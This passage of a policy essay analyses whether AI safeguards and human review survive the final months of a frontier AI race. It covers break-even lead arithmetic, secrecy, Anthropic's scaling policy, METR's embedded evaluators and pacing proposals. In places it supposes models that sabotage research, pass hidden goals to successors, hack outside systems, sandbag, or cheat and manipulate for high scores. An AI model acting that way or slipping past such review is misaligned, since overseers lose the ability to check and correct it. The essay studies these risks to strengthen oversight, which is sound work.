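If all six hold, the leader has the least time for checking when a missed problem would do the most harm. But some are weaker than others, and a couple prove less than they seem to.

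### Faster work and a shorter lead

Human review slows a project by a larger percentage as AI gets faster, as Amdahl's law predicts, and the effect could become extreme during takeoff. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much compute would make takeoff about five times as fast. A two-day review would take up about 0.5% of a year-long takeoff. With ten times the compute, takeoff would last 73 days and the review would take up 3% of it. With a hundred times the compute, takeoff would last about two weeks and the review would take up 14%.

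However, a two-day review shortens the lead by two days, whatever the speed of the AI. The leader loses more only if faster AI also produces more work to review. That happens in ordinary research, where agents keep writing code. But a plan for a decisive action is a single piece of work, and it doesn't get longer because a model wrote it in an hour instead of a week. So the speed of AI is a good reason to expect pressure on routine review in the run-up to the action, but a weaker reason to expect pressure on the review of the action itself.

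Earlier safeguards lower the overhead a leader can sustain later only if they slowed it by more than its break-even overhead. A leader with a three-month lead and 18 months of work left has a break-even overhead of 17%. If safeguards slow it by 10% for the next 12 months' worth of work, it has 1.8 months of lead left for the last six months' worth, and its break-even overhead rises to 30%. If they slow it by 20%, it has only 0.6 months of lead left, and its break-even overhead falls to 10%.

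A leader can also lose time to things unrelated to safety, such as a failed training run or a rival's good idea. The last safeguards have to fit into whatever lead remains, so this reason holds more often than we would expect from overhead alone.

### Wider permissions

An agent doing routine research needs code, data and compute inside the company. A decisive action has to affect other AI projects, which are outside the company, so it conflicts directly with limits on what the agent can access and do.

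How much access the model needs depends on the action. An AI that disables other projects' computers would need open network access and the freedom to respond without waiting for approval. An AI that only designs something for people to build could stay behind the existing restrictions. But building takes time, which uses up some of the leader's lead, and the leader would have to rely more on reviewers to judge the design before anyone built it.

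An AI's permissions would be harder to keep narrow if the other side resisted. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent AI's attempt to neutralize a nuclear deterrent. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state would adapt to an action against it, and a model limited to steps approved in advance would be at a serious disadvantage. Fearon's argument may also be a reason not to attempt such an action at all, since the action could fail even with every safeguard removed.

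### Unfamiliar plans

Other analysts disagree with Fearon. According to Rendall and colleagues, some worry that advanced AI could find a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defense that lets nothing through. These analysts have had years to study the question, with no deadline, and they still disagree about what such an AI could do. A review team would have two weeks to settle a similar question about one plan and decide whether the plan served a purpose the model had not disclosed.

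Reviewers of routine work, such as code changes, have seen thousands of examples, so they know what a normal one looks like, and the company can measure how often they miss planted flaws. But they have no normal example of a decisive action. The company could test them on invented plans with known flaws, but it wouldn't know whether a real flaw would resemble the invented ones.

The word "quickly" matters in this premise, because a leader can choose an action partly for how easily people can check it, and can start reviewing drafts months ahead, while research continues. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies may need explicit contingency plans for events such as a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, and people could prepare those in advance too. Early preparation helps most if humans devised the plan for the action, and much less if the plan comes from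 the newest model a few weeks before the rival catches up. In that case, the difficulty of judging an unfamiliar plan is probably the strongest of the six reasons.

### Secrecy

Racing tends to encourage secrecy, which Rendall and colleagues say makes it harder to debate the risks in public. A leader planning a decisive action has another reason to hide it, because a rival that found out might speed up or attack. States that feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage have sometimes started preventive wars.

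Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a project, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing the data centers of a nuclear power. But they think a government would be more likely to take the risk if it could see the other side's AI rapidly improving itself. It would see roughly this shortly before a decisive action.

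Still, a leader can keep a plan from its rivals without keeping it from everyone. Outside evaluators can see confidential evidence, as METR did at Anthropic, and a few well-informed outsiders are much better than none.

Secrecy inside the company may do more damage. Suppose, for illustration, that only 30 of its 2,000 technical staff know about the plan. Then only those 30 can review it or object to it, and many of them will have helped write it. The company could bring in more reviewers, but each one makes a leak more likely.

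### One irreversible failure

Companies usually improve their safeguards by studying failures. The AI Futures Project points out that this doesn't work when a single failure is irreversible, so assessors have to estimate the danger beforehand. It compares AI with aviation, where American rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. For AI companies, it gives the example of limiting risk to roughly 1% a month, and warns that even this might be extremely hard to achieve.

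An audit that checks only a sample of actions will probably miss a single irreversible one. The safeguards therefore have to meet a higher minimum standard, and the control margin shrinks unless the leader adds further measures.

But this doesn't show that the leader will remove safeguards. A leader that understands the danger has a strong reason to add them. Its choice depends on how it weighs the danger of acting too soon against the danger of letting a rival go first.

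### How fear can work in both directions

Suppose a leader believes that acting today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that two more weeks of review would lower this to 15%. If a rival gets there first, the leader expects a 60% risk. If x is the chance that the rival overtakes it during those two weeks, the risk from waiting is

15% × (1 − x) + 60% × x = 15% + 45% × x.

This is below 20% as long as x is below about 11%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how much depends on the leader's opinion of its rival. If the leader expected only a 30% risk from the rival, it would accept up to a 33% chance of losing its place. If it considered defeat as bad as a catastrophe, it would accept only about 6%.

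That last attitude is plausible. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare it to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. People who think this way can agree that the action is very dangerous and still cut the review short.

Believing the danger is high can also make people want to stop. Paul Christiano, who fears an early AI takeover, has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better, as thezvi reports. Amodei rejects a general pause, but he calls the present the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" and wants developers to slow down enough to get through it safely. So at least one leading developer says it intends to do the opposite of what the pessimist predicts.

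The same essay also says that the right choices can make the risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, TheZvi replies that Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of leading the field to set an example. A chief executive who thinks ordinary caution has already made the risk small will expect little benefit from another two weeks of review. This belief might weaken the last safeguards more than fear of a rival would.

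### Why the last safeguards might hold

The best argument for optimism is that, under the break-even formula, a leader that has kept most of its lead can tolerate much heavier safeguards at the end than it could a year earlier.

The developer can also concentrate its reviewers on one project. Suppose 200 reviewers, each working 40 hours a week, normally check a million agent tasks a week, which gives them about 29 seconds per task. If they all spend two weeks on the plan for a decisive action, they can review it for 16,000 hours, far longer than the developer could spend on each routine task.

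So many reviewers can't all be experts in the relevant field, and some of the checking has to happen in sequence because parts of a plan depend on one another. A company also can't show a plan to 200 people and expect it to stay secret for long.

The decisive action also depends on months of earlier work, including the training of the model that proposes it. If an earlier model has already passed its own goals on to that model, as the AI Futures Project fears could happen, even a careful review of the final plan may come too late. The leader needs good routine safeguards throughout the earlier work as well as a good review at the end.

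If no rival can attempt a decisive action yet, the leader may have more time to check its work than pessimists assume. But a leader with a comfortable lead also has less reason to try something so drastic. So the developers that attempt a decisive action may mostly be those that expect to lose their lead soon, and they will have little time for checks.

Trying to get ahead can also use up the slack it was meant to create. TheZvi argues that when Anthropic races to the front so that others will copy its safety practices, it also pushes them to race. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, and that a company behind the leader can still set an example, though a less powerful one.

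Finally, a leader that expects the action to end the race does not need to save any lead time for afterwards, so it can use all of it on safeguards. This is sensible if the action works. If the action fails, or stops only some of the rivals, the leader has no lead left and its rivals have good reason to be hostile.

### The last six months, month by month

An example with illustrative numbers shows how these reasons combine. The leader has six months of work left at full speed, and its rival is three months behind. The rival uses no safeguards that slow it down, so it finishes after nine months. The leader attempts its decisive action during the final month's worth of work.

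In the first case, adequate safeguards slow the leader by 30% throughout. In the second, they slow it by 20% at first, but the overhead needed to prevent a catastrophe grows by half with each month's worth of work, as AI gets faster and its plans get harder to judge. The break-even figures are for the start of each month's worth of work, and the lead figures, in months, are for the end.

| Month's worth of work | Constant overhead | Break-even overhead | Lead left | Rising overhead | Break-even overhead | Lead left |
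|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 2.70 | 20% | 50% | 2.80 |
| 2 | 30% | 54% | 2.40 | 30% | 56% | 2.50 |
| 3 | 30% | 60% | 2.10 | 45% | 63% | 2.05 |
| 4 | 30% | 70% | 1.80 | 68% | 68% | 1.38 |
| 5 | 30% | 90% | 1.50 | 101% | 69% | 0.36 |
| 6 | 30% | 150% | 1.20 | 152% | 36% | −1.16 |

If overhead stays constant, the leader can keep its safeguards and still finish after 7.8 months, 1.2 months before the rival. It could use that lead, about five weeks, for an extra review of its plan and finish level with the rival. Even if it kept one month in reserve for afterwards, its break-even overhead for the last month would be 50%, well above the 30% it needs.

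If the overhead of safeguards rises over time, the leader can't keep adequate safeguards to the end and still finish first. It enters the last month with a lead of 11 days, but adequate safeguards would delay it by 46 days, so the rival would finish 35 days earlier. To stay first, the leader has to cut its overhead by about three quarters in the same month that it attempts the decisive action.

The leader with rising overhead has no obvious warning. After two months it has slightly more lead left than the leader with constant overhead. Its overhead stays below the break-even figure until the fourth month, when the two are almost equal, and is well above it by the fifth. A company that only compared the current month's overhead with the break-even figure would not notice the problem until most of its lead had gone.

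Small changes in the assumptions reverse the result. If the rising overhead starts at 10% instead of 20%, the leader finishes 0.9 months ahead, and it stays ahead for any starting point below about 14%. If the overhead starts at 20% but grows by a third each month instead of by half, the leader finishes about a week ahead. The leader also stays ahead if each of its delays slows the rival by at least 28% as much, which is possible if the rival depends on copying the leader.

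So the outcome depends more on how quickly the necessary overhead grows than on whether there is a race. The example also leaves out uncertainty about the lead, and that uncertainty would put more pressure on the safeguards.

### When to spend a lead

A leader with constant overhead has 1.5 months of lead left for its last month of work, almost exactly what the safeguards in the other case would require by then. This suggests the leader should save its lead for the end. The AI Futures Project agrees that slowing down late is worth more than slowing down early, because going too fast is more dangerous at high levels of capability and better models get more done in the extra time. The Project criticizes rules that hold research to a constant share of compute, because most of the delay they create comes at relatively low levels of capability.

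Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar case for the United States in 2024, arguing that a healthy lead would let it "cash in" part of that lead on safety during takeoff. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China wouldn't start a preventive war first and that the American government would want to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration wants to do so, although Amodei mentions a White House accord that supports placing independent evaluators inside AI companies.

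Companies that save their lead for later may have the same problem. The AI Futures Project itself warns that a postponed slowdown may never happen. A government might change its mind, or people might not all accept that AI had reached the agreed danger point until it had already passed more dangerous ones. An early slowdown also sets a precedent and gives people practice at slowing down.

A leader saving its lead for the last six months also has to know when those months begin. thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs the crucial events to come after 2027, or if it has no fallback in case they don't come in 2027. The company could easily miss the right moment by waiting for a perfect one, or use up its lead on a false alarm and have none left for the real emergency.

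The developer can also lose the lead it has saved. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the results. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary heavy use. The article also reports that Chinese developers released 16 models in a single month while Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. The number of models is little evidence of their quality, but these rivals clearly weren't waiting.

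A rival's surprise advance could wipe out the lead even faster. Forethought considers a long international pause in which everyone keeps building data centers but agrees not to use the most dangerous software. One project that broke the agreement in secret might then reach superintelligence within a week, and fear of this would tempt others to go first. That scenario depends on years of accumulated compute, so it doesn't describe a company that pauses for a few weeks. In the plan Forethought criticizes, compute grows about fivefold a year at first. At that rate, a three-month pause would add enough compute to make the later takeoff about a third faster.

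We can combine the benefit of waiting with the risk of losing the lead. Suppose a month of slowing down near the end is worth v times as much as a month now, and the saved month has a chance h of disappearing in each of the n months before the leader uses it. Saving is better if

v × (1 − h)^n > 1.

If the leader has a 5% chance each month of losing its lead, a month of lead saved for six months has a 74% chance of surviving, so slowing down later must be at least 1.4 times as valuable as slowing down now. That threshold rises to 1.9 times at a 10% monthly risk and 3.8 times at 20%. If better models would double the value of a month's safety work by then, the leader should save its lead when the monthly risk is 10% and use it now when the risk is 20%.

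Security is therefore worth improving early, because it lowers h. The AI Futures Project adds that going slowly while security improves might leave the United States with a *larger* lead over China at superhuman capability levels, since China would have less to steal in the meantime. It estimates the US lead in raw capability at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped.

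This favors slowing down early if the nearest rival copies the company's work. If the nearest rival does strong research of its own and the company's security is decent, the company should probably save most of its lead, but use enough of it early to keep its routine safeguards working.

### A tendency or a certainty?

The pessimist's argument convincingly describes a tendency, but it doesn't show that failure is inevitable. Several pressures tend to weaken safeguards at the end of a race, and some can reinforce each other, as when secrecy reduces the number of people who can judge an unfamiliar plan. But in the example with constant overhead, a leader with only a three-month lead over a rival moving at full speed keeps adequate safeguards until it finishes.

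A single case could disprove the claim that leaders inevitably drop their safeguards when they attempt a decisive action, but it could not prove it. Since the first attempt might also be the last, useful evidence has to come from smaller decisions beforehand.

The most useful measurement would be how fast overhead grows. Each month, a developer could record how much blocking review and human approval delay a fixed amount of research, and what share of planted flaws reviewers catch. If the delay stayed flat for a year while AI became much faster, and reviewers caught at least as large a share of the flaws, the constant-overhead case would look realistic. If the delay grew by half every month, the leader should expect to run out of time.

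A company could also count how often people made exceptions in the weeks before each launch, such as widening a model's permissions, shortening a review or closing a warning without investigating it. A rise before every launch, including the most dangerous ones, would support the pessimist. If exceptions rose before minor launches but fell before dangerous ones, that would suggest people concentrate their attention when it matters. Comparing launches made when a rival is close with launches made when none is would help to separate race pressure from ordinary deadlines.

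Companies could also have executives and reviewers rehearse a decisive action in a simulation. They could randomly vary the length of the lead and the familiarity of the plan, and give some groups no rival. If reviewers missed as many planted flaws in six weeks as in two days, the main problem would be their understanding rather than the race, and a longer lead wouldn't help much.

One test may come in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether to extend its pretraining delay. If it extends the delay while its rivals keep releasing models, that would be good evidence that a leader can put safeguards first even when doing so uses up its lead. If it starts pretraining on time, we will learn much less, because its safeguards may be ready by then.

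## What could keep safeguards in place until the end of a race?

In January, Anthropic will decide whether to extend its pretraining delay, and nobody outside the company can make it wait. This lack of outside enforcement matters little until a developer's lead is too small to absorb the delay its safeguards cause. The company in the example with rising overhead began its last month of work 11 days ahead and needed safeguards that would have delayed it by 46 days, so a remedy that works only for developers with large leads would not help it.

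### Promises a company makes to itself

A developer can set thresholds in advance, while it is calm, and promise to stop if it crosses one unprepared. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023 and loosened it in February 2026. The promise was part of the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, which attached safety and security measures to each level of capability, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A board member defended the more flexible replacement as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

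Some people had believed that the policy would bind Anthropic even if the company later wanted to back out. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalls Anthropic employees saying so on more than a dozen occasions.

A smaller promise had lapsed earlier. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level before it reached the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under third-level protections without fully defining the fourth level. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old rule, and that its policy did define capability thresholds for the fourth level. But the detailed warning-sign tests it had also promised were missing.

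The February policy fails the test almost by design, because Anthropic now promises to delay only if it believes it is leading. A company 11 days ahead could sincerely conclude that it was no longer ahead, and the promise would then no longer apply. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

A threshold can be useful as a warning even if crossing it doesn't stop work. thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR compared her colleagues' November report with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On November 10, Anthropic accepted in an amended stock market filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. That admission might have stopped work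 under the old kind of policy, but the new kind lets the company respond as it thinks best.

A company can also give one person the power to stop a training run or withdraw a model. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer signs off on a risk assessment before each more powerful training run, according to Freedom Bunker. The AI Futures Project suggests naming in advance who may withdraw a misaligned model from internal use. Such an officer could act within hours, fast enough even if the company leads by only 11 days.

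But executives can overrule employees. The day after OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, the New York Times reported that the company's executives had dismissed safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. An officer would be harder to ignore if only independent directors could fire the officer and any refusal to sign automatically became public, but the directors would still have to prefer losing the race to overruling the officer.

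### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Each leading developer would give a team of outsiders lasting access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks already have government supervisors working alongside their staff. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that the evaluators could check what a company does "at the level of nuts and bolts".

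In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Under the terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted content.

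That is much more access than evaluators had before, but less than an employee has. It excludes customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture. Architecture could matter a lot for AI control because it affects whether anyone can read a model's reasoning. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and needs the company's approval to publish. CNA adds that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that the companies choose their own reviewers.

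METR's acceleration report came from a separate, earlier arrangement, but it shows the effect redactions can have. Without the redacted evidence, the public has to trust METR's judgment more than it ideally would, Infobae reports. McCandlish argues that helping other developers go faster would have made the risks worse, according to ETV Bharat. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the evidence from rivals, but a much weaker one for keeping it from a regulator bound to secrecy.

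Independence is another difficulty. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it depends on their cooperation, and some of its staff have close friends there. A researcher who co-wrote the acceleration report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, according to Mother Jones. METR has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to step aside. METR also has trouble hiring enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, and the shortage would get worse if every developer had to admit a team.

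METR has nevertheless been willing to criticize its host, Anthropic. In May, METR found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said that Anthropic's public August report understated how fast the company's work was accelerating.

Criticism of this kind takes time to have an effect. METR spent 11 weeks on the acceleration report, and a leader with an 11-day lead could have finished the race long before publication. Embedded staff might notice a dropped safeguard the same day, but the announced terms don't give them power to stop anything, so someone else would have to act on what they found.

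### Four rules for every American developer

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing frontier AI development across all companies. Their letter, reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company not to slow down alone. According to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*, Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel trapped because someone less careful will take their company's place if it stops, and they may help cause enormous harm if it continues.

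A common rule would remove much of that dilemma, because a company that obeyed it would not fall behind others that also obeyed it. In Gan's model, one developer slowing down alone achieves only about a quarter of the improvement that a common rule would. The AI Futures Project published four candidate rules in August, a week after the employees' letter.

| Rule | What companies would have to do | How auditors would check | How a company might get around it |
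|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all working compute to serve outside customers | Look for any other use of the chips | Generate training data beforehand |
| Minimum shares of compute | Use at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research | Inspect compute records and published safety work | Have a customer produce training data and send it back |
| Older models only | Use only models trained at least nine months ago for AI research | Judge which activity counts as AI research | Disguise research as other work |
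| Cap on assessed risk | Stay below a set level of risk, such as 1% a month | Average the estimates of several outside assessors | Put pressure on the assessors |

The Project treats the pause as a stopgap until the government can set up either the shares or the age limit. The risk cap would come last because it needs the most preparation.

Under the minimum shares, a company with a million chips would have to devote 700,000 to customers and 250,000 to safety, leaving 50,000 for making models more capable. The obvious way to cheat would be to label capability research as safety research. The Project would counter this by making companies publish the results and nearly all the code from their safety share. A company that used those chips for capability research would then supply all the resources but share the benefit with its competitors. The safety share would still contribute something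 to capabilities, and the Project allows for this by counting the safety work as worth another 5% of compute spent on capabilities.

Publication could also make the safety research worse, because a company might refuse to run experiments on its best models if it had to reveal how they work. So the Project would start with a safety share of about 5%, let auditors approve some secrecy, and raise the share only once the arrangement produced useful work.

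The age limit is simpler to describe. If METR's 3.6-month doubling time continued, a model nine months behind one with a 27-hour time horizon would have a horizon just under five hours. The gap would probably be smaller in practice because the rule would also slow the arrival of new models. The limit would keep the newest and least understood models away from the research that produces their successors, giving them less chance to sabotage it. Customers would probably also get new models before AI researchers could use them, which would give the public more warning.

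If three companies each independently ran a 1% risk of catastrophe per month, the chance of at least one catastrophe would accumulate to 40% over 17 months. That is still well below the 75% that the Project uses as its example for a takeoff at full speed.

Rules about chip counts and training dates are the easiest to enforce against a desperate leader, because they leave little to argue about. The risk cap depends on judgment, which the company would dispute most when its lead was smallest. The Project still considers a well-run cap the best of the four, because it tightens as the danger grows and rewards a company for adopting burdensome safeguards. If the assessors were weak, though, the cap could displace cruder rules that would have kept working.

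thezvi has similar doubts about compulsory risk reports, because a determined company could comply on paper. As evidence, the post points to the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53, a California AI safety law. A critic's list reprinted by thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes that framework as weaker than the company's own policy, with no binding provisions on models used internally. Internal use is where AI control matters most.

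### Who controls the regulator?

Any of these rules gives officials power over companies worth trillions of dollars. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the people who would have the power to shut it off. Le Pogam also expects companies with large legal teams to write the rules and shut everyone else out, according to Freedom Bunker.

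The objection is strongest against the risk cap. A government could pressure assessors to punish a company it disliked or excuse one it favored, and nobody could prove that their judgment was biased. The AI Futures Project accepts this but replies that compute shares apply equally to every leading company, so officials would have to ignore a clear breach to favor one, which is easier to expose.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues treat misuse of the regulator as a reason to choose policies carefully. They want any intervention to avoid concentrating power in a few companies or putting cautious developers at a disadvantage. If an AI research threshold is crossed, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

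That last idea partly answers the worry that sick people may die waiting for a treatment that faster AI would have found. One question on ChinaTalk's podcast was how many cancer cures would be lost to an 18-month pause. The worry is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. With 70% of compute reserved for customers, doctors and scientists could keep using existing models, probably at lower prices, but they would still lose whatever only the next model could do. Whether this is worth it depends mostly on how dangerous the next model is, and people disagree about that too.

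### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In the November essay, Amodei asks Congress for five measures rather than a general pause: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a way to pace frontier AI development.

The speed limit is a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could use a much more capable new model for safety work but not to develop later frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a shorter version.

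If models kept arriving about every six weeks, as Anthropic's did between July and October, a 60-day wait would always keep the newest one out of capabilities research, and the second newest would be available only about half the time. With a 90-day wait, both would always be off limits. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days.

Freedom Bunker objects that 60 to 90 days is a large share of any American developer's lead. This is less of a problem between American companies. If the leader trains a model 30 days before its rival trains an equally good one, and both wait 60 days, the leader can use its model on day 60 and the rival on day 90, so the gap is still 30 days.

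This could fail if the law copied the definition in Anthropic's voluntary wait, which covers models that advance the frontier. A follower that merely matched the leader might then not have to wait. In the example, it could start using its model on day 30, while the leader waited until day 60. A leader with a short lead would have a strong reason to fight the rule or to deny that its model advanced the frontier. Comparing each model with the same company's earlier ones would avoid this problem.

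The exemption for safety work is another weak point. A law could have evaluators, rather than the company, decide what counts as safety work. But the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, so the evaluators would face many hard cases.

Critics also doubt that Anthropic is lobbying for what the essay describes. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, argues that Anthropic is lobbying for minimal oversight. According to Diario TI, an Anthropic draft bill that became public in October would have overridden state laws, whereas the essay calls for a federal minimum that states can exceed.

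### Limits on capability

For the last of the five principles, Amodei would rather limit capability than compute. An agency would set capability thresholds, and a company could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold without matching improvements in safety. The essay gives no values for the thresholds.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a related proposal on the same day. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes a plan in which developers would agree on a series of limits and show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so each limit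 would be a score that no company could go below without permission from the others or an agreed judge.

A single number such as perplexity is appealing because companies could compare themselves without revealing how they train their models. Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and offered to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success at tasks.

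The last objection is the most worrying for AI control. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano warns that today's training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. A limit that encouraged more training for high scores could keep perplexity steady while making the models harder to control.

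A broader index would be harder to game. The AI Futures Project suggests using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index with some secret tests added, and having auditors look for models that companies deliberately trained to do badly. Nathan Lambert, an AI writer, argues on ChinaTalk that nobody can really measure the frontier, but he still prefers pacing to a pause. Even a poor measure could prompt evaluators to look more closely, though relying on one as the only brake would be risky.

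Diario TI notes that OpenAI's version gives the government no specific role. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, and Mark Zuckerberg has already used the word "cartel" about this kind of coordination. According to Știrile ProTV, Amodei has asked the government to consider exemptions that would let American companies set safety standards together. A statute would avoid most of this problem, because the companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal.

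Even with an exemption, companies could still cheat on a private agreement. Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate because each fears how the others will respond if it cheats. The AI Futures Project thinks trusted risk assessments could let companies slow down step by step on this basis, but warns that a single defector could send everyone back to racing. This risk grows when a leader expects its next action to end the race, because it then has no later retaliation to fear. An agreement that held for years could therefore fail in the last month.

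### The White House Accord

The main agreement in force is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI.) The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to four layers of control:

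- Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies have until December 31 to form the internal teams and hire the auditors. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors should be in place a month before the standards are.

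The Accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". Basu reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start".

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may go. The layers could still help a careful leader indirectly, because rivals that had to monitor their own agents would bear some of the same control overhead. But the standards would have to be strict enough to impose that overhead, and a company about to lose its place could ignore them without breaking any law.

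IANS quotes the text in *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." At the signing, however, Trump predicted a winner and a loser and "probably" no second place. An administration that sees the race this way seems unlikely to hold back a leading American developer whose lead is running out.

### When the rival is abroad

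American law can bind every American developer but not Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project replies that China might choose to slow down too, and that American companies would gain practice for a later treaty. The Project also thinks China would need a year to catch up, which would leave time for a useful delay even if China kept going.

The Project's other reply is that the United States could speed up again if China drew close. This is sensible national strategy, but it means that domestic rules fail the same test as Anthropic's promise. They would slow the country down while it had a comfortable lead and stop doing so when the lead was nearly gone. The companies would then go through the most dangerous part of the race with whatever safeguards they still wanted.

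Congress could write a domestic rule so that an emergency suspends the speed limit but not the requirements for monitoring, evaluators and completed review before any irreversible action. Those safeguards would slow the leader somewhat, but to drop them the government would have to decide openly that the delay had become too great.

An agreement that included China would come closer to passing. The Project thinks it could gain years or even decades, compared with a year or so from domestic rules. Such an agreement would need much stronger verification, because a state can hide data centers and tamper with equipment in ways that a company probably can't. Possible tools include equipment that restricts a data center to serving existing models and devices that monitor traffic between chips. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller step that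 Amodei welcomed.

None of this machinery would be ready if governments started building it in the last month of a race. Christiano wants a slowdown now, partly to build enough security and oversight for a sharper slowdown later (Christiano and Wiblin). Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether aggressive pacing should begin today, but they all support a moderate trial. They would start by having companies devote 5% to 20% of their compute to published safety research, which would test the auditors while mistakes were still tolerable.
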